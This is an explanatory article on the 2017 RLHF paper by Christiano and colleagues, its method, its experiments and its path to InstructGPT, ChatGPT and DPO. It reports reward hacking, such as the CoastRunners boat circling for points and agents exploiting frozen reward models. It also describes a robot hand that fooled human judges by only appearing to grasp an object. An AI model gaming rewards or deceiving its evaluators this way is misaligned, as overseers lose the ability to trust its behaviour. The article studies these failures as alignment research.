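# Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences: The 2017 Paper Behind RLHF

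## The problem of specifying goals, and the authors' case for learning them

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) is a machine-learning paper by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, who worked at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind. They trained software to play video games and control simulated robots using human judgments instead of a preset score. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the score the software aimed for. The method, later named reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard way to train chat assistants such as ChatGPT. The authors also meant it as a contribution to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

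### How written rewards go wrong

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system, usually called an agent, by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent acts in an environment such as a game. At each step it receives an observation (the picture on the screen), takes an action (a joystick move) and gets a number, the reward. The part of the agent that chooses actions is its policy, which training adjusts to increase the total reward. The rule that scores behaviour is called the reward function. It defines the task, so if it is wrong, more training makes the agent better at the wrong task.

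A scoring rule for chess or Go is easy to write, because a short script can check who has won. Most of what people want done is harder to score. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Amodei gave the example of holding a good conversation, a goal with a great deal of detail in it. A programmer who tried to write all of it down would take a very long time and probably make an error, but a short rule would leave most of the goal out.

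The boat-racing game CoastRunners is an example of a rule gone wrong. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but they earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI researchers trained an agent on the score, assuming that it would track progress in the race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Amodei and Jack Clark, describes the result. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Points like these, which reward steps on the way to a goal, are called a "shaping" reward. They make learning easier, but they can also change which policy is the best one, as DeepMind (2020) pointed out in discussing the same race.

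Amodei concluded that a small change in the reward can greatly change an agent's behaviour, and that a designer cannot easily predict that behaviour by reading the reward function. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well on the stated reward but fails at the task its designers intended.

A year before the preferences paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, listed five research problems and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker (negative side effects), or poke a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying things out (unsafe exploration). Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift). If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision (reward hacking). The fifth problem,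 scalable oversight, is that a person could judge the robot's work well by inspecting the office for hours, but nobody has time to do that for every training example.

Amodei and colleagues argued that reward hacking has general causes and that telling designers to be more careful will not cure it. One cause is that an agent observes the world only through imperfect senses. Another is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A robot's use of bleach may normally track how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, a mathematical paper from 2022, supports the view that the problem is general. It examines when an agent can raise its score on a stand-in reward with no risk of lowering its score on the true one. If the agent may adopt any policy, including randomised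 ones, and the two rewards rank policies differently, this is possible only if one of the rewards is constant, and an agent can learn nothing from a constant reward. When the choice of policies is limited, the guarantee can also hold for rewards that are not constant.

One remedy proposed in 2016 was to train a model to predict the reward, check it against occasional human judgments, and use its predictions the rest of the time. The 2017 method is a version of this. The same authors had also warned that a learned reward function may be open to hacking too if it gives absurdly high values to some unusual inputs, so they knew that learning the reward would not by itself end reward hacking.

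### Recognising what one cannot perform

Demonstration is the obvious alternative to writing a rule. In imitation learning the agent copies what a person does, and in inverse reinforcement learning it infers a reward function from the demonstration and then trains on that. Either might have worked for the boat race, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the course. But both need a person who can perform the task, and Christiano and colleagues had in mind tasks that nobody can perform, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very nonhuman body. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work, used a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot as its main example. A person with no skill in robotics can tell in a few seconds which of two clips looks more like a backflip. Training on these choices produced a more elegant flip than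 training on a reward function the team had spent two hours writing by hand.

People could, in principle, hand out the reward themselves at every step. The cost rules this out, because modern RL systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore put a reward model between the person and the agent: a neural network that learns which behaviour people prefer and supplies the reward in place of a hand-written function. People then judge less than one percent of what the agent does. The authors wanted a method that would meet four requirements:

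1. It handles tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but cannot necessarily demonstrate it.
2. People who are not experts can do the teaching.
3. It scales to large problems.
4. It is economical with people's feedback.

### What already existed

The basic ideas all predated 2017. In 2008 Knox and Stone, in *TAMER*, had people watch an agent play Tetris and give its moves numerical rewards. The agent built a model of those rewards and chose whichever action the model rated highest. By its third game it was clearing more than 50 lines on average, and it learned about ten times faster than the best agents that trained without a person. A year later, in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, the same researchers said that anyone who knows a task should be able to teach it, regardless of programming skill. But TAMER needed a person to watch the agent as it acted,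 and it had worked on tasks that, according to Christiano and colleagues, an agent can learn orders of magnitude more quickly than theirs. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, applied live ratings to deep learning three months after the preferences paper appeared.

The case for comparisons also predates the 2017 paper. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli observed that an expert may recognise good behaviour but be unable to demonstrate it, and proposed having the expert compare two short runs from the same starting point. The 2017 authors say they followed this form of questioning closely. Wilson and his co-authors, however, had a program answer the questions instead of a person. The program knew a hand-designed target policy and, with some random error, favoured the run closer to what that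 policy would have done. Their method also needed a simulator that could start from any chosen state, and it modelled the expert's preferences as distance from one ideal policy.

The most similar earlier methods came from a French group. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) designed *APRIL* with robot swarms in mind, where an expert can neither write a reward function nor show the robots what to do. Their agent performs a whole run, the expert says whether it beats the best run so far, and the agent updates its estimate of what the expert values. A couple of dozen such rankings were enough on two small problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and dosing a simulated cancer patient. The estimate was limited to a weighted sum of features of the run. Christiano and colleagues describe these features as hand-coded, which is not quite fair to the 2012 method, since it builds them by clustering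 the robot's own sensor and motor readings.

Two years later, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) described a loop that resembles RLHF in *Programming by Feedback*. The computer proposes a behaviour, the user compares it with an earlier one, and the computer updates its model of the user's preferences and searches for a better behaviour. The model allowed for user mistakes, and the group used the method to program a Nao, a small humanoid robot. They also ranked forms of teaching by how much they require of the teacher. Writing a reward function requires the most, followed by demonstrating a behaviour, correcting an attempt, and comparing two attempts. They conceded that the long demonstrations in their 2012 work made ranking errors more likely.

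Christiano and colleagues say their contribution was to scale up learning from human comparisons. Earlier comparison methods had worked on small discrete problems or on machines with about four degrees of freedom. The 2017 experiments used simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and Atari games that the agent had to learn from the screen image. These tasks required deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward model. Having people compare short clips instead of whole runs helped limit the human time needed. The team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, with less than ten times the human time. Most of the judges were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task.

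The authors add that their setting is a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (also known as an assistance game), a 2016 framework in which a human and a robot play a game and both try to maximise the human's reward function. In their version, the human can act only by stating a preference between two clips.

### The work as alignment research

Alignment takes up only a few sentences of the paper. In the introduction, the authors write that agents often satisfy a simple reward function without satisfying the people who wrote it. They say this difficulty is behind recent worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They write that letting people communicate their actual objectives to agents would be "a significant step" towards addressing those worries. The rest of the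 paper is mostly about engineering, though the authors end by hoping that powerful RL systems will serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". OpenAI was more direct in its post of 13 June 2017, which opens by presenting the removal of hand-written goals as one step towards safe AI.

Amodei explained the reasoning further when he spoke to Wiblin that July. He described the method as a loop in which a human trains a model of what they want and an RL algorithm maximises that model. The human keeps comparing clips of the algorithm's latest behaviour. As the agent improves, the clips differ in subtler ways and the model learns finer distinctions. Amodei placed the work on the "reward hacking, scalable supervision side of things". The loop helps with reward hacking because the human sees what a slightly wrong reward leads to while there is still time to correct it, and with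 supervision because the human needs to look at only a small fraction of the behaviour. He claimed only a little progress on one safety problem.

This reflected Amodei's view of how to do safety research. He distrusted long chains of argument about future AI that nobody could test. He preferred to look for problems that appear in weak systems today and would appear again in very powerful ones, work on them where experiments are possible, and update the techniques as systems improve. Many of his colleagues at OpenAI doubted that useful safety work could begin yet, and some considered the preferences paper ordinary machine learning. He granted that they might be right, since future systems could be so different that the paper would prove to be "mostly just ML work". He was content with that bet because the work might give the researchers a head start, and otherwise they would merely have done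 some machine learning.

The bet is as safe as Amodei made it sound only if ordinary machine learning does no harm. Elsewhere in the conversation, which took place five years before ChatGPT, he said he did not think his safety work in general slowed AI down. If anything, it might speed progress up a little, "although that's probably a minor effect". He also warned that because the method relies on human judges, AI systems might trick them. This had already happened on a small scale. OpenAI reported that a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead held its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to grasp it.

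### From a method to a research agenda

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned the method into a programme for alignment as a whole. Its co-authors included Legg and Martic, who had worked on the 2017 paper with Leike. In this programme, the reward model learns what to achieve, and RL separately learns how to achieve it. The aim is a single technique for many problems, since an accurate enough reward model would penalise damaging side effects, cheating when no one is watching and resistance to being switched off.

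All this assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues illustrate the second assumption with an analogy from computer science, where finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take extremely long, but checking a proposed trip is quick. As a counterexample, they note that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question may be no easier than answering it, although asking for an explanation as well gives the judge something to check. They say that success is not guaranteed, and they set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow. They describe the uncertainty over whether better reward models can stop agents from exploiting the models' errors in practice as "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

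Some results, such as machine code or the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem, are too hard for an unaided person to judge. The agenda proposes recursive reward modeling for these cases. People first use ordinary reward modeling to train an assistant on a narrow task that they can judge. The assistant then helps them judge the work of a more capable agent, which can help with the next one, and so on. If the aim is an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, reading a whole novel for every judgment would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, and an educated person could check each one.

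The person still has to divide the judging into parts that together cover everything that matters, because the new agent may behave arbitrarily in any aspect they leave out. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the division and another look for what it omits. They could not say whether an assistant's small mistakes would become larger ones in the agent it helps to train. If these errors stay within bounds, the first agent is aligned, and each round of reward modeling yields another aligned agent, one could argue by induction that the whole chain is aligned.

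## How the 2017 algorithm works and what the experiments found

The 2018 agenda builds on a training loop that Christiano and colleagues first ran on Atari games and simulated robots. The loop trains two neural networks together: the policy and a reward model that predicts a reward for each step. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator, and an RL algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
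2. The system picks pairs of clips from this behaviour and sends them to a person, who can answer that the left clip is better, that the right clip is better, that they tie, or that it is impossible to tell.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the answers collected so far.

The policy goes on practising while people answer, and each update of the reward model changes what it practises for.

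The predicted reward replaces the game's own reward, so in principle any RL algorithm would work. But the predicted reward keeps changing during training, so the researchers chose policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that led to high reward and had already worked with changing rewards. For Atari they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which learns how much reward to expect in each situation and shifts the policy towards actions that do better than expected. For the robots they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much a single update can change the policy. Because TRPO can explore too little when the reward changes, they tuned a bonus for keeping the robot's actions varied.

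The loop does not depend on these algorithms. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up that shares three authors with the 2017 paper, replaced A2C with deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible action. The agents still learned, but scores on individual games changed a lot. On the driving game Enduro, with labels from a program, the 2018 agent scored about 1,600 and the 2017 agent scored zero. On the shooting game BeamRider, the 2018 agent scored 3,000 to 4,000 and the 2017 agent scored 10,000.

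### From comparisons to rewards

A person's answer contains no number, but the policy needs one at every step. Christiano and colleagues got from one to the other with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one option is preferred. Let R₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of the first clip, and R₂ the same sum for the second. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

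P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the sums are 2 and 1, P is 0.73, and if they are equal, P is 0.5. P depends only on the difference between the sums, as in the Elo system for chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Adding the same amount to every step's reward would not change P, so the authors shift the predictions to an average of zero and rescale them to a fixed spread before the policy trains on them.

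Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly its probabilities fit the answers. For one comparison the loss is

−(μ₁ ln P + μ₂ ln(1 − P))

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose the first clip, the values are reversed if they chose the second, and both are 0.5 for a tie. The system discards "can't tell" answers. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second. Reducing the total loss raises predicted rewards in clips people chose and lowers them in clips they rejected. Each answer covers a whole clip, so the model can only learn which moments mattered from what many preferred clips have in common.

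Under the formula, people make mistakes mainly when two clips are close in quality, and almost never when one is far better. But real judges sometimes press the wrong key on an easy pair, so the paper assumes a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random. A random answer is equally likely to favour either clip, so the probability becomes 0.9P + 0.05, and the 0.73 in the example falls to 0.71.

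The allowance matters most when the model is confident and the person makes a mistake. Suppose the two sums differ by 10 and the person picks the lower-scoring clip by mistake. The plain formula gives that answer a probability of about 0.00005 and a loss of 10, and the loss keeps growing with the gap. With the allowance, every answer has a probability of at least 0.05, so the loss from one comparison never exceeds about 3. The mistaken label also has almost no effect on the model, because making the gap slightly smaller would barely reduce the loss. Without the allowance, a single mistake could undo a distinction that many correct answers support.

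The 10 percent allowance for random answers implies that 5 percent of answers to easy pairs are wrong. Ibarz and colleagues found mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of their human labels, so the allowance was about right or slightly low. Errors at that rate did little harm in most of their games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. In *B-Pref* (2021), Lee, Smith and colleagues built simulated judges with various human failings and used them to test a re-implementation of the 2017 method and a newer method on walking and manipulation tasks. Both methods often did poorly when the judge gave wrong answers, for example by reversing one in ten. The formula they give for the reward model has no allowance for random answers, so the result does not show how much the 2017 correction would have helped.

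The formula also gives events the same weight wherever they occur in a clip. A person who mostly remembers the end would not judge clips this way, and one of the simulated judges in *B-Pref* also gives later events more weight.

### Choosing the questions

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks. Each trains on its own random resample of the comparisons, so some comparisons repeat and others are left out. The system normalises each network's predictions, then averages them to get the reward. To keep the networks from memorising a small set of answers, it holds back about 37 percent of the data to test each one, and adjusts a penalty on large weights according to how much worse the network does on that data than on its training data.

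The system also uses the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show people. It draws ten times as many pairs as it will show, has each network predict the probability that a person will prefer the first clip, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. It would choose a pair with predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 over one where all three networks predict 0.6. The idea is that a person's answer is most useful where the networks disagree.

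People made comparisons more often early in training than later. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips of an untrained policy acting randomly. In Atari, people compared 500 pairs of such clips before training began. The rate of comparisons then fell gradually, reaching half its initial level after two million steps for the robots and five million for Atari. This schedule balanced the need for a good reward model from the start against the need for comparisons from situations the agent would reach only later. In Atari, the reward model was also trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that old clips would not outweigh new ones.

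### Learning tasks without seeing the score

Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a reward function. Christiano and colleagues trained agents in three ways: on human comparisons, on synthetic labels from a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, and by ordinary RL on the true reward. They hid the reward function from the agents in the first two groups and used it to measure the results of all three.

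The researchers tried to ensure that the agent learned its goal only from feedback. Many simulators end an attempt when the robot falls over, which can teach the agent that falling matters, so they removed these endings. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen and the speedometer in Enduro. They dropped the robots' usual penalty for using a lot of force because a person watching a clip cannot see force.

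The contractors who judged the behaviour had fairly exact instructions. They were told to judge Hopper, a one-legged robot, first by how far its centre moved to the right, and to break ties by its height. They had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. The experiments therefore test whether people can convey a goal already defined for them, which is easier than judging by their own sense of good behaviour.

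In the eight robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. Human comparisons ranged from half as effective as synthetic ones to equally effective, depending on the task. But on Ant, a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked clearly better. The researchers had asked the human judges to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which was a helpful intermediate goal. The hand-written reward included a similar bonus, but it helped less.

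More surprisingly, agents trained on 1,400 synthetic labels slightly outperformed agents trained on the true reward, even though a program had derived the labels from that same reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model gives credit to any behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which makes the task easier to learn. In the conference version, they added that the scale of the rewards or the bonus for varied actions might explain the result instead. In reviews later released by NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer called the result "highly unexpected" and found the explanation unsatisfying. Matthew Rahtz, who independently reproduced parts of the work, found some support for the first explanation. When Rahtz trained a reward model for Pong on synthetic labels, it seemed to give a small reward each time the agent hit the ball, although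 the game rewards only points. Rahtz observed this by watching a graph, and nobody in these studies tested the explanation directly.

The Atari games were harder than the robotics tasks, and the team collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games. The paper's text lists runs with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels for comparison, but these numbers seem to have been copied by mistake from the robotics experiments. The same passage discusses results with 3,300 labels, and a later table by Ibarz and colleagues lists the 2017 Atari runs with 3,300 and 5,500 labels.

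With 3,300 synthetic labels, agents matched or came close to ordinary RL on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert they eventually came close, but learned more slowly. They never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout, though they improved substantially and often passed the first level of Space Invaders. Agents trained on human comparisons generally did as well as or slightly worse than agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, and often about as well as agents trained on 40 percent fewer. The paper attributes this shortfall to human error, disagreement between contractors, and contractors' uneven working hours, which could concentrate the labels in a few stretches of training.

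Qbert, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks, was the clear failure. With human comparisons, the agent never got past the first level. The authors thought that short clips of the game might be confusing to judge. In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote more bluntly that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games such as Qbert and Breakout.

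In Enduro, an agent trained on human judgments scored higher than one trained on the game's score. The player scores by overtaking cars, which an agent driving at random almost never manages, so A2C had little to learn from. Synthetic labels had the same weakness. Human judges preferred clips in which the agent made any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent feedback it could learn from before it could overtake.

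Such help can also backfire. In later experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, human judges of Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The resulting reward model sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to miss the ball and get an easy hit when play restarted. In both games, agents trained with human labels did clearly worse than those trained with synthetic labels. People's hints about how to reach a goal can thus distort the goal, as the shaping rewards did in the boat race.

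### New behaviours and what they cost

The method is meant for tasks that have no reward function, and Christiano and colleagues tried three:

- Hopper learned to do backflips, landing upright and repeating the move, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.
- Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour.
- The Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars instead of overtaking them, from about 1,300 comparisons. It managed this for much of the game, but changes in the background confused it.

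According to OpenAI, the Hopper policy built up about 70 hours of simulated experience during the person's hour of feedback. For Atari, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours, which would cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage. Renting a machine with one graphics processor cost about $25 a day. The paper concludes that reducing the number of comparisons further would soon bring little benefit, since computing already cost nearly as much as labour.

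These figures cover one successful run by people who already had a working system. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) reported spending about $850 on computing over eight months, much of it on failed or repeated runs.

### Which parts matter

To find out what each part contributed, the authors removed or changed one at a time and retrained with synthetic labels.

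The most instructive failure came from collecting all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. As a policy changes, it reaches situations that the early clips didn't show, where the reward model's estimates may be wrong. If those estimates are too high, training steers the policy toward those situations, and there are no new comparisons to correct the error. The authors concluded that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training.

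Ibarz and colleagues confirmed this with a different test. They froze the reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. They found loopholes in the reward models, and their predicted reward rose while their game scores collapsed. In the original runs, new comparisons kept arriving and could lower the reward for such behaviour once it became common. The researchers found lasting reward hacking only where feedback had stopped.

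Clips also worked much better than single frames, which would have required far more comparisons for the robots to reach the same performance. A longer clip gives more information per comparison but less per frame. Very short clips save little time, since a person still needs a moment to understand the scene. The researchers therefore looked for the shortest clip length at which judging time grew in proportion to length, and settled on one to two seconds.

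The advantage of comparisons over scores depended on the task. The authors preferred comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently, but in this test a program supplied the exact total reward of each clip, so human inconsistency could not affect the results. Comparisons still worked much better for the robots, where the size of rewards varies widely and is hard to predict. In Atari, where the authors had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was consistently better.

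Choosing pairs by disagreement was the least convincing part of the design. In some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from it and dropped the ensemble, which had slowed their updates. Rahtz also had more success with random pairs in early trials, and suggested that the networks' predictions may differ most on strange clips, leaving too few questions about ordinary ones. By contrast, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used disagreement throughout because it had reliably produced better policies than the other selection methods in *B-Pref*. These studies used different tasks and RL algorithms, which may explain the conflicting results. Rahtz's agents learned Pong from synthetic labels and learned to keep level with other cars in Enduro from human labels. They did so without the ensemble,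 the falling question rate or the allowance for random answers, so none of these is essential on such tasks.

### How much the human experiments prove

The paper's graphs may make the comparison between human and synthetic labels look more secure than it is, because small gaps in either direction could easily be luck. Each synthetic curve averages five runs for the robot tasks or three for Atari, but each human curve is a single run, and RL results can vary greatly by chance alone. When Rahtz reran a successful job three times on a very simple task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, only one run worked.

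The paper's researchers supplied some of the feedback themselves. For lack of time, one of them judged two of the eight robotics tasks, and they gave all the feedback for the three new behaviours. The experiments therefore show that contractors could teach tasks with a known score, and that the researchers could teach tasks without one. In their announcement, Leike, Martic and Legg wrote that as little as half an hour of a non-expert's feedback could be enough, even for entirely new behaviours, but the paper does not support the part about new behaviours. The evidence of success on those behaviours also comes from videos, since there was no true reward to measure.

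Two of the three reviewers at NIPS thought the method added little to earlier work, and one called it a trivial extension. The third wanted to know how closely the learned reward matched the true one, but recommended acceptance and expected the paper to attract a lot of attention.

OpenAI reported that a robot hand only seemed to grasp an object. The judges approved because they could not see depth in the flat video image, and the reward model correctly learned to predict their approval. More runs and more contractors would only have confirmed the mistake. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy to see how far the hand was from the object.

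## From game clips to chat assistants

Later work in games and robotics mostly tried to get more out of each human judgment. Ibarz and colleagues had an expert play the game first. Their agent imitated the expert and then improved through comparisons, which typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where random play rarely finds anything worth rewarding, the agent made no progress from comparisons without demonstrations. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) worked without demonstrations. They let the robot explore by itself before anyone judged it, so that even the first clips showed varied behaviour, and they rescored all its past experience whenever the reward model changed. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, while the 2017 team had used 900. Both studies relied mainly on labels from a program, and the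 human trainers in the robot experiments were the researchers themselves.

### Keeping the model close to its starting point

The larger change was the move to language models, which learn from a huge body of writing to predict the next piece of text. The language model is the policy, a prompt replaces the game state, and a whole answer replaces the clip. People choose the best of several answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each answer a single score.

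Hopper started out flailing, but a language model can already write fluent English before any human feedback. Training has to redirect that ability without destroying it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an OpenAI project that included Christiano, Brown and Amodei, therefore charged the model for moving away from its starting point. They trained it to maximise

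E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, ρ)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π the model in training and ρ the model it started from. E means the average over prompts and over the answers π writes. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) over the same answers. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. The number β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the new model is 100 times as likely as the old one to write a certain answer, that answer loses 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46 points. The team had scaled the rewards so that the starting model's answers had a standard deviation of 1, so this penalty is noticeable, but a high enough reward can outweigh it.

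Without the penalty, a model rewarded by an automatic sentiment classifier for positive text wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The text didn't have to make sense to score well. The penalty keeps answers within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. It also preserves variety, because a model that always gives the same high-scoring answer has moved far from its starting point, so the penalty is large.

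A programming error showed how much of the model's fluency comes from the penalty. The error reversed the sign of the reward but left the penalty's pull towards natural language intact. Because the instructions told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model learned to write only that, in fluent English, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

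### Learning to summarise

Ziegler and colleagues started from a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They trained it to write in a particular style using only 5,000 comparisons. In each comparison, a person chose the best of four short continuations of a passage from a book. Judges then preferred the trained model's cheerful continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time, and its vividly descriptive ones 86 percent of the time.

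Summaries went less well. With 60,000 labels, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 71 percent of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and 98 percent in its summaries of news articles. The judges still preferred these to summaries written by people, 96 percent of the time for Reddit and 84 percent for news, but they liked the first three sentences of the source text even more.

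The judges had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset from each model. The copying model produced 26 and 29 accurate summaries on the two datasets, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. But the researchers also suspected that judges looked for copied text because that is a quick way to check accuracy. The reward model had learned the judges' preferences, which differed from what the researchers wanted.

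They blamed the quality of the data, and partly the way they had collected it. As in 2017, people had judged the model's latest output while training continued, so careless labels could enter the training before anyone noticed them. This method seemed to help with summaries, where about two-thirds of the time judges preferred the result to that of a model trained on comparisons collected in advance, but it made no difference for style.

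Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, switched to collecting comparisons in large batches and retraining between batches. They gave judges detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work throughout. The dataset had about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They used this feedback to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and judges preferred its summaries to the original posters' summaries 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43 percent.

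Some of the advantage came from the feedback models writing longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between feedback and imitation for models with 6.7 billion parameters. The feedback models also wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news, so what they learned was not specific to Reddit. The judging took thousands of hours, and the RL for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor. The team could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations, so the experiment does not show whether collecting comparisons is a better use of people's time than collecting demonstrations.

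### InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Claude's predecessor

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to almost anything a customer might ask of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the models, called InstructGPT, in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
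2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons for the reading time of nine answers. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from these.
3. The model from step 1 practised on 31,000 further prompts and learned to score well on the reward model, with a KL penalty for moving away from the step 1 model. The RL algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which, like TRPO in the 2017 robot experiments, keeps each update small.

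Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behaviour. On tasks such as summarising a given text, 21 percent of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41 percent of GPT-3's. Training the largest InstructGPT model this way took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3.

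This result concerns usefulness rather than knowledge or skill. GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced more story prompts. RLHF lowered the model's scores on some standard tests of reading and translation, a drop the team called an "alignment tax". They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the RL stage. InstructGPT also usually did what users asked even when it could cause harm, and when told to be toxic, it was more toxic than GPT-3.

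OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, in the same three steps, using conversations in which human trainers had played both the user and the assistant. Anthropic, which Amodei and Brown had co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had described a similar assistant that April in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The team collected fresh comparisons and updated both the reward model and the policy about once a week, partly restoring the continuous feedback used in 2017. They found that the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain required about four times the divergence.

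### Removing the reward model

PPO is difficult to run and requires a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains directly on the comparisons. DPO relies on a relation between the reward and the best policy, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out in three steps.

**Write down the best policy.** For any reward r, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is

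π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer, ρ(y|x), by exp(r(x, y)/β), which is larger when the reward is higher. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over every possible answer, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x), because there are far too many possible answers. Ziegler and colleagues had already used this formula in 2019 to estimate how close their training came to the best possible result.

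**Solve for the reward.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

**Compare two answers.** The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β ln Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. If y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one, the difference is

β ln(π(y₁|x) / ρ(y₁|x)) − β ln(π(y₂|x) / ρ(y₂|x))

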